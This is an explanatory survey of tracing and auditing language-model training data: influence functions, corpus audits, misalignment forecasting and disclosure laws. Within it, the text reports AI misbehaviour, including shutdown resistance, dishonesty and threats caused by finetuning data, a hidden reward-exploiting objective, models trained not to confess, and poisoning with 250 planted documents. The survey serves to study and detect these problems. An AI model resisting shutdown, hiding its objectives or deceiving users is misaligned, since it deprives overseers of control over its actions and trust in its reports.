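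| (−2, 2) | (−1, 2) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | (1, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Points at x = −2 have no effect on the line's height at x = 2. The influence formula correctly gives them zero influence, but multiplying the gradients without the curvature correction does not.

### Approximations for language models

The estimate works well here because the model is at a unique minimum and the loss rises in every direction from it. Language models usually don't meet these conditions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse.

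*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and add a small constant, called damping, so that the inverse exists. The result then describes a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps its parameters and outputs close to what they were, rather than the effect of full retraining. The method would probably miss a document's part in a larger reorganisation of the model during training.

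H is also far too large to store. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 billion billion entries. K-FAC, one of the main approximations, treats each layer of the network separately and replaces its curvature matrix with two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this cuts a trillion entries to 2 million. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in each direction.

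*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. TrackStar estimates curvature from how these compressed gradients vary across documents and queries. It gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, such as those due to the wording of a question template. It also scales every gradient to the same length so that documents with unusually large gradients do not dominate. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

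Both methods normally use gradients from the finished model, which can hide when in training a document mattered. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how far individual examples moved 18 Pythia models towards their final parameters. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology contributed relatively more later. An example can move a model towards its final parameters without giving it an ability, but the pattern suggests that a ranking computed only from the finished model is incomplete.

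### Facts, procedures and themes

Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, were the first to apply influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared short phrases with the answer but were otherwise barely related to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a story about a lonely spaceship computer and another about a man struggling to survive in a desert. People identified the common theme after seeing the passages, so such examples are suggestive at most.

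Training passages had almost no influence unless words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. A document that mentioned Florence before Dante, for example, would do little to help a model complete a sentence about Dante with "Florence".

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual answers with simple mathematical reasoning. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Scoring the whole corpus for even one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each (2.5 billion tokens).

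| Share of questions whose answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For questions about the slope of a line, influential documents often showed how to calculate a slope, in code or a formula. At least one such document was among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, while the answers to most factual questions each depended on a different set of documents. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on documents that demonstrate a procedure, and factual recall more on documents that state the fact.

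The evidence is less clear for facts than for procedures, since the top documents did not contain the answer to 45% of the smaller model's factual questions or 70% of the larger model's. The sample may have left out the relevant documents. It could also have missed rare documents that mattered for reasoning, but Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the sample, in documents that had low influence. Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for reasoning, which fits the mixed results of retraining with and without code.

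Chang and colleagues searched the full 160-billion-token corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, rather than a sample, for documents related to 5,415 facts. BM25 placed a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. This test favours TrackStar somewhat, because both the method and the training step use the passage's gradient.

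Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved did not state the fact being traced. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about another man named Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name. Tracing also showed that some answers marked wrong were correct. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian", and the top passage correctly described him as both.

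### Testing influence scores by retraining

None of these studies retrained the model without the pretraining documents they had identified as responsible. In a controlled evaluation in late 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues ran a retraining test with small GPT-2-style models. They removed all the sentences they could find with a particular property and confirmed that the retrained model did worse on that property. They then tested whether influence scores for the original model ranked the removed sentences highly. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as the capital of Poland.

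In the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing a grammatical pattern usually cut accuracy to chance or below. Removing facts lowered accuracy much less, by 3.7 points from 18.8% in a model trained on a general corpus and by 3.2 points from 20.5% in one trained on Wikipedia. The evaluation therefore used only the questions that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong, which left 52 facts for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

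The team scored about 5 million sentences for each query and checked the top ten:

| Removed property | Top-ten sentences with the property, best influence method | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| Words allowed after "there are" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative, such as "anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | 100% |
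| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

Influence scores do find relevant text, but for facts, 66% of the top sentences under K-FAC in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names. This fits the earlier finding that removing every document with both names does not remove all knowledge of a fact. However, some results may be artefacts. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which probably ranked highly because scaling the gradients to equal length gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

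The ranking method explains much of the apparent conflict between BM25's low score on facts and Chang and colleagues' results. Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training sentence's score for a wrong statement from its score for the correct one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", this cancels the shared words and leaves BM25 searching for little more than "France". BM25 improved substantially when they ranked by the correct statement alone. So keyword search is still the better starting point for finding where a corpus states a fact, and influence scores can add documents that affect the answer without stating it.

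K-FAC worked best for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while the method without a curvature correction was consistently the weakest. All the models were small, and the team trained each only once. The results are more encouraging than those in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, where Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most tests. They attributed this to errors in the approximations, incomplete training, and the fact that a change in parameters does not always produce a matching change in behaviour.

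### Finding the examples behind misalignment

Finetuning sets are small enough for researchers to score every example and retrain many times. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment. After finetuning on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then removed a fifth of the examples and finetuned again, with 12 runs for each condition:

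| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard, a safety classifier | No significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | About 47% |

Influence scores captured something that the harmfulness ratings missed, but removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left most of the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about the full effect, so low-influence examples were not harmless. Part of the difference may also reflect how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, down from about 95%. Scores from one model also worked less well for choosing another model's data.

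A search for the training documents behind a particular answer can be drawn to the answer's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of the model's internal activity along a direction associated with a trait, such as "evil". For an answer that advised violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws, ordinary influence functions pointed to themes such as legal terms and tax relief, while the concept version pointed to oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Filtering data by the concept version's scores also changed misalignment more reliably in tests with four finetuning datasets.

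A much faster method measures how strongly each training example activates the trait's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence, but it sometimes failed on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, whose content has little visible connection to evil. It did best on a real set of conversations. Finetuning on all of them raised a score for evil answers from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, while finetuning on the safest 5% raised it only to 0.8 and improved instruction following just as much.

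A whole document can be too large a unit for this kind of filtering. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, discuss a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but noticeably worsened the model's general predictions. When Coalson and colleagues instead discouraged the model from learning selected tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Rathi and Radford's medical filter also did less unintended damage when it removed tokens instead of documents.

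### Models that learn from their own answers

In reinforcement learning, the training data include answers that the model generates during training, so tracing a behaviour means finding the answers whose rewards taught it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested such tracing on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to respond to one nonsense word with another. Nautiyal controlled the extra rewards that taught this response, so the responsible answers were known. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the responsible answers reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect.

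Standard attribution methods identified the responsible answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance. Ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, also did so, and it matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three training runs. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and learns nothing when they all receive the same reward. The extra rewards created differences within these groups, so gradient size mostly showed which steps had changed the model. Among those steps, every method performed at about chance.

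Scoring individual answers gave inconclusive results. At the stage Nautiyal analysed, the model already used the nonsense word in most answers, so an answer's ordinary probability under the model predicted whether it contained the word at least as well as the gradients did. After a correction for this, one attribution method ranked an answer with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, compared with 50% for guessing. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the method worked or that it did no better than chance. With a new sample of answers from the second run's model, the 62% fell to 53%.

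The gradients of the nonsense word's tokens were more consistent, pointing in the expected direction in all three runs. Scoring short passages may therefore work better than scoring whole answers, as with toxic language. Nautiyal tested only one small model and one algorithm, on a behaviour that a simple word search could find. A habit spread across a whole answer, such as flattery, would be a harder test.

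## Auditing a model by inspecting its training data

An auditor who has the training data can look for the source of a problem before the model gives a bad answer. Few people have that access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists training data among the things available only with full access to a model, which usually only its owner has, although developers such as Ai2 publish their training data. With the data, an auditor can check whether a corpus contains a certain password or test question. Auditors have a much weaker record of predicting whether a corpus will make a model dishonest.

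### Sources, dates and missing text

An audit usually starts by listing where the text came from and when it was written. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, the web corpus behind Google's T5 models. C4 has 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents, all from a single web crawl in April 2019. Its largest source was Google's patent website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations. Some patents had also been scanned with error-prone software.

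Web pages rarely carry a reliable date, so Dodge and colleagues took a random million addresses from C4 and looked up when the Internet Archive had first saved each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, but the Archive had saved only about 65% of C4's addresses, sometimes months after the page appeared. They also searched C4 for benchmark questions and answers. Depending on the benchmark, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers appeared word for word.

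Inspecting a finished corpus does not reveal what its filters removed. C4's developers discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, and Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without that step to examine the discarded pages. The list had removed 42% of documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

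The word list explains only a little of the scarcity of African American English, though. The dialect made up 0.07% of documents in the final corpus, and restoring the 42% of its documents that the list removed would raise that to about 0.11%. The classifier used to identify the dialect was trained on tweets, so it may also have missed it in longer texts.

Dodge and colleagues then compared the corpus with a model's behaviour. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so the corpus average hid differences between sources. Dodge and colleagues present the link between corpus and model as a correlation, and it rests on two groups.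 *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reviews later audits, which have looked for personal information in several corpora and checked whether websites had consented to the use of their text.

### Searching and sampling

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a full-text index of 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web pages selected for a Swiss language model. Unlike Infini-gram, which matches exact strings, the index can also find other forms of a word and misspellings. Ordinary searches averaged less than 0.2 seconds, while those that allowed for misspellings averaged up to 3.5 seconds, depending on the language.

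Counting the documents that match a phrase can overstate the amount of misinformation in a training corpus, because some of those documents may reject the claim. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched an English collection for "vaccines cause autism", the top five pages for the exact phrase included one that asserted it, one that asked the question and answered "No", and one that reported a court ruling against it.

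Without a phrase to search for, an auditor can read documents at random, which works well for common material. If 1% of a corpus is spam, a sample of a million documents will put the share within about 0.02 points of the truth. It works badly for rare material. Suppose someone has planted 250 documents in a corpus of 1 billion, the number that was enough to plant a simple behaviour in models of every size tested. A random sample of 1 million covers a thousandth of the corpus, so each planted document has a 99.9% chance of escaping it:

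chance of at least one = 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ = 0.22

More than three-quarters of such samples contain none of the planted documents. A sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading them at one minute each would take a person almost 23 years without a break, and the reader would still have to recognise the planted document.

### Classifiers and rare documents

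A classifier can check every document, but rare targets cause a different problem. Suppose 10,000 documents in the same corpus are bad, and a classifier catches 99% of them (99% recall) but also flags 1% of harmless documents.

| | Bad documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,990,100 |

The classifier flags about 1,000 harmless documents for every bad one. A developer who wants to delete the bad documents may accept this, since it means losing only 1% of the corpus. But the flagged set is of little use to an auditor who wants to know what the bad documents say, because the auditor would have to read through so many harmless documents to find each bad one. Reducing this to one harmless document per bad one would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

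A second classifier with the same error rates would cut the ratio to about ten to one if its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's. But the mistakes will often be related. For example, all four toxicity filters that Henderson and colleagues tried on court opinions made the same mistake about a quoted racist law.

Passwords and access keys are easier to audit for, because a scanner can check whether they work. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such data. The scan found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 223 that allowed full write access to software projects on GitHub. Somebody had pasted one key for a company's cloud account into a chatbot conversation that ended up in a public collection, and about 18 copies of the key then spread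 to other datasets. Ayrey's employer, Truffle Security, sells tools for finding such secrets. The scan does not show whether any model trained on these datasets would repeat a key.

No such test exists for most of what an auditor cares about. Checking whether a medical claim is true requires an expert or a reference database, and checking whether a set of examples will make a model dishonest requires training a model on them.

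### Working back from a suspect answer

Auditors can narrow the search by starting with an odd behaviour and tracing it to its source with text matching or influence functions. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents one tool that finds unintended behaviours by questioning a model and another that traces them to particular finetuning data. The paper reports such behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and the open Tülu 3 models. Some models rejected true facts when a question presented them in a certain format.

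Murray and colleagues blame the way developers assemble finetuning data from separate batches, each meant to teach one thing. If most questions in a certain format come from a batch about correcting false claims, a model may learn to treat the format itself as a sign of a false claim. Every example in the batch can be correct, so an auditor can find the problem only by checking which answers accompany each format across the whole dataset, not by judging examples one by one.

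*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case in Claude Opus 4.7. A dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, and Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model. The company then used what it had learned to train the next version.

### Whether readers can predict side effects

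Ye and colleagues tested whether anyone could have predicted such an effect. They collected 6,575 small finetuning datasets, each of which made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. Many of the datasets looked as natural as real finetuning data. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet the model finetuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

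Machine-learning researchers read 64 of the datasets and predicted which of eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guessing scores this high because most datasets caused several of the behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Much of its lead over guessing is real, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for 67% of the datasets. When only the behaviour that each dataset was selected for counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and guessing 12.5%.

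For 20% of the datasets in the collection, three language models all failed to pick the intended behaviour. Some of these may not be real failures, because the models could have named another behaviour that the dataset also caused. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues finetuned again. But 72% of the datasets had a similar effect on all five other models tested, so the effects usually come more from the data than from the peculiarities of one model. Among the datasets where all three language models missed the intended behaviour, the share was lower, at 53%.

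An auditor checking a new dataset has a harder job than these readers did, because they do not know whether the dataset has any side effect. Every dataset in the collection was included because it had one, and the readers chose from a list of eight.

### Alignment Forecasting

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 finetuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each question is about how likely it is that finetuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. Some of the datasets are harmless, some contain one flaw in one field (flattering business advice, for example), and others are real finetuning data, mostly with flawed examples mixed in.

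To find out which failures emerged, Chen and colleagues finetuned the models and asked each one 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure, 20 times per question, before and after finetuning. They counted a failure as having emerged only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless finetuning caused in the same model. They then tested forecasts on 426 cases that combined the five most capable models with nine datasets, none of which they had used to build the forecaster. The failure emerged in 22% of these cases.

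Their forecaster uses four signals, all available before the target model is finetuned:

- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in other finetuning runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset would teach this failure. One language model samples 100–200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another turns the report into a score.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failures. This signal is meant to capture the risk of emergent misalignment.
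- **Starting rate:** how often the model already chooses the bad answer.

A logistic regression combines them. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

z = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × starting rate

If all four signals are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, z rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. Coherence and breadth rise and fall almost exactly together, so the regression cannot separate their effects. The negative coefficient on coherence therefore does not mean that consistently bad data is safer, and leaving coherence out does not change the results.

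Chen and colleagues judged the forecasts mainly by AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged got a higher forecast than one in which it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), and lower is better. Forecasting 22% every time would score 0.17.

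The four-signal forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80. Frontier models that estimated a probability from 100 examples alone scored from 0.48 to 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when it was also given the four signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate than the forecaster's, with a Brier score of 0.206 against 0.134. The frontier models therefore seem weaker at identifying and weighting the relevant facts than at reading the data.

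Comparing the forecaster with versions that never look at the dataset shows how much the data itself contributes:

| Signals used | AUROC, all cases | AUROC among cases of the same failure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.148 |
| All four | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.134 |

Reading the data gives a modestly better Brier score than predicting from each failure's base rate, or how common it is. In one of the paper's comparisons, the full forecaster scores 0.140, which would make the improvement even smaller. But a failure's base rate is the same for every dataset, so a developer who uses it to choose which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception will do no better than chance. Reading the data helps considerably with that choice.

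The forecaster is much less informative about models than about datasets. Three of its four signals are the same whichever model the developer plans to finetune, and reading the data did not improve its ranking of models for a fixed dataset. It therefore estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general, with only a slight adjustment for the model.

### Using forecasts to filter data

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. They told a language model which failures the forecaster expected and why, then had it remove examples. In a test mixture, this raised the share of deliberately poor programming answers it caught from 2% to 21%. Part of the gain came from wording, since a more neutral prompt without the forecasts caught 9%.

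They then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public finetuning set. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models gained less misalignment when finetuned on the filtered data than on all of it. But most of the reductions were tiny, and for GPT-4.1, deleting the same number of conversations at random worked better.

The benefit of filtering was unclear in open conversation. An automated auditor held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and another model rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before finetuning, 2.95 after finetuning on all the data and 2.91 after finetuning on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the last two, and the filtered version did slightly worse in shorter conversations. There may have been little to remove, since UltraChat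 contains few bad examples. The forecaster may also have learned to predict answers to multiple-choice questions better than behaviour.

All of this concerns finetuning sets of 1,000 examples. Nobody has shown that the same approach can predict the effects of a pretraining corpus, where the auditor would sample a far smaller fraction of the text.

### Simulating a dataset's effect

When the text gives no readable clue, as with subliminal learning, a report on its contents will not help. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, therefore used the model's internal activity instead. They ran each training example through the original model, recorded the activity at the last token and averaged it over the dataset. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions:

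new activity = ordinary activity + α × dataset average

where α sets the strength. No parameter changes, but the model should behave a little as if it had trained on the data. They tried this on datasets that gave Qwen3-14B hidden preferences:

| Preference | Original model | Predicted | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
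| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in any of the four datasets, so even a rough warning is an advance. The first two predictions were close, the third had the right direction but missed most of the effect, and the fourth had the wrong direction. The results may also overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best, while an auditor would have to choose one without knowing the outcome.

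The simulation took roughly a fifth of the computing time of finetuning, but a developer with a small dataset might still prefer to finetune a trial model and test it. The method would be more useful for large datasets, but these would usually mix biased examples with ordinary ones, and averaging over them might hide the signal from the biased examples. Wang and colleagues left such mixtures to future work.

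### Data audits and tests of the finished model

Testing the finished model requires no prediction, but the tester has to find the behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This result does not show how much access to training data helps, because the teams also had other auditing tools.

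Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, examined an open reconstruction of that model. They added a small set of parameters trained to make finetuned models describe their own behaviour. The model then reported 16 of 52 related behaviours, up from 2, but never the objective behind them. Its training documents and demonstrations would be an obvious place to look for that objective.

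Sheshadri and colleagues measured success rates on a larger scale, using 56 models that each hid one of 14 behaviours and had been trained not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model, and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied raw texts. Success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. With the same tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but showed almost no improvement on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations.

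Neither approach covers the other's blind spots completely:

| Problem | Inspecting the data | Testing the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after a secret trigger phrase | Possible if a search picks out the repeated phrase | Easy to miss without knowing the phrase |
| Test questions in the corpus | Direct evidence | A high score looks like ability |
| Traits with no readable sign in the text | Easy to miss | Possible if someone asks the right question |
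| True facts that are new to the base model | Invisible without testing the base model | Shows up as more factual errors |

Shenoy and colleagues report a case that favours testing a model over inspecting its training data. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. Their finetuning data was either harmless or encrypted, so reading it might have revealed nothing. The added parameters led to a correct description of the behaviour in 58% of attempts.

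The two kinds of audit can also guide each other. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. Someone with the training data could have found the same clue by counting which employers the users mention.

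However, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it received summaries of 50 test conversations, partly because it spent its time on suspicions from the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. A long inventory of a corpus could distract an auditor in the same way, so a suspicion from the data is most useful when it leads to a specific test.

If the test confirms the suspicion, retraining the model without the suspect data is the most direct way to find out whether that data caused the behaviour, though auditors can rarely afford to do this for a pretraining corpus.

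## Auditing when the training data are not public

The training corpora of most widely used models are not public, so outsiders cannot search or sample the text as they can for Olmo 3. They must rely on what the developer discloses and what they can infer from the model. A European Union law and a California law now require some disclosure.

### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of the content used at every stage of training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must fill in. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market when it began. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million,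 whichever is higher.

California's governor approved the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) (AB 2013) on 28 September 2024. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, and the first training-data disclosures were due by 1 January 2026. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists 12 items that the disclosures must include. The section exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and national-security systems available only to federal bodies.

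| Subject | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Number of data points, as a range if the developer prefers |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, general description of the rest | Sources or owners of all datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer used any, and the type of media | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
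| Web crawling | Names and behaviour of crawlers, and the top 10% of sites by amount of content | No separate item |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Dates | Latest collection date, and the crawling period | Collection period, and date of first use |
| Cleaning | Handling of copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and for what purpose |

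Developers were slow to comply with the EU rule. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the same group's website, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The group grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, an open Swiss model, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+.

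Many of the low grades reflect missing details. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the sites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most developers that used Common Crawl, which periodically publishes a new collection of web data, did not state which versions they had used. In a similar document for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

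The California disclosures are also broad. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### Predicting behaviour from a summary

Readers can use a summary of the training data to make some predictions about a model's knowledge. A model is unlikely to have information about events after the latest collection date in its summary unless it can search for them. According to its summary, the Polish model Bielik was trained on legal and administrative text from Poland and the EU, and on Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A reader could reasonably expect Bielik to handle Silesian and Kashubian better than a similar model trained without such text.

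Predicting skills is harder because the template does not require the exact mixture. Two models trained on 5% and 25% code could have identical entries, though the second would probably be much better at programming. The middle size band covers a 10,000-fold range, and the top one has no upper limit. Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a dataset, notes that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with 3 billion parameters all fall into the top band.

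A developer must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. A developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed. Such a dataset would be more than three times the size of HC4, the medical corpus that changed how small models prescribed pain relief.

The summaries are least useful for predicting dispositions such as dishonesty. Finetuning on about 6,000 examples was enough to cause emergent misalignment, but a developer could include such a dataset under a general description of its synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers cannot use it to predict how those releases will differ.

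### The case for summaries and Orr's criticism

The European Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders, and people whose personal data developers have used, to enforce their rights. It also expects them to help researchers study risks and to help companies that build on a model check the diversity of its data. Predicting behaviour is not their main purpose. California's attorney general argues in a court filing that disclosure "will help consumers decide if they will use a generative AI model" (quoted by MLex in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). Even a short summary can give an auditor a starting point if it names a public dataset, which anyone can then search.

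Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that listing a dataset's contents reveals little about why developers chose them. For example, outsiders do not know how the crawlers run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI select pages. The selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr also objects that documentation written afterwards makes improvised decisions look like an orderly plan, and so makes them harder to contest.

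The EU template largely confirms the first point. Its section on removing illegal content expressly excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable. Developers must describe their general approach to selection only when they use part of a large public dataset. California does require developers to state the purpose of their datasets and of any cleaning, but OpenAI's broad categories suggest that a developer may give little detail.

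An auditor who wants to predict a model's behaviour needs the rule used to select its training data more than the reason for that rule. The word list used to clean C4 removed many documents in African American English, whatever its developers intended. The reasons matter more to someone who wants to challenge the rule or propose a different one.

### Trade secrets, security and xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It argues that the law is too vague, compels it to speak and would force it to give up trade secrets. Popular AI reports its claim that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

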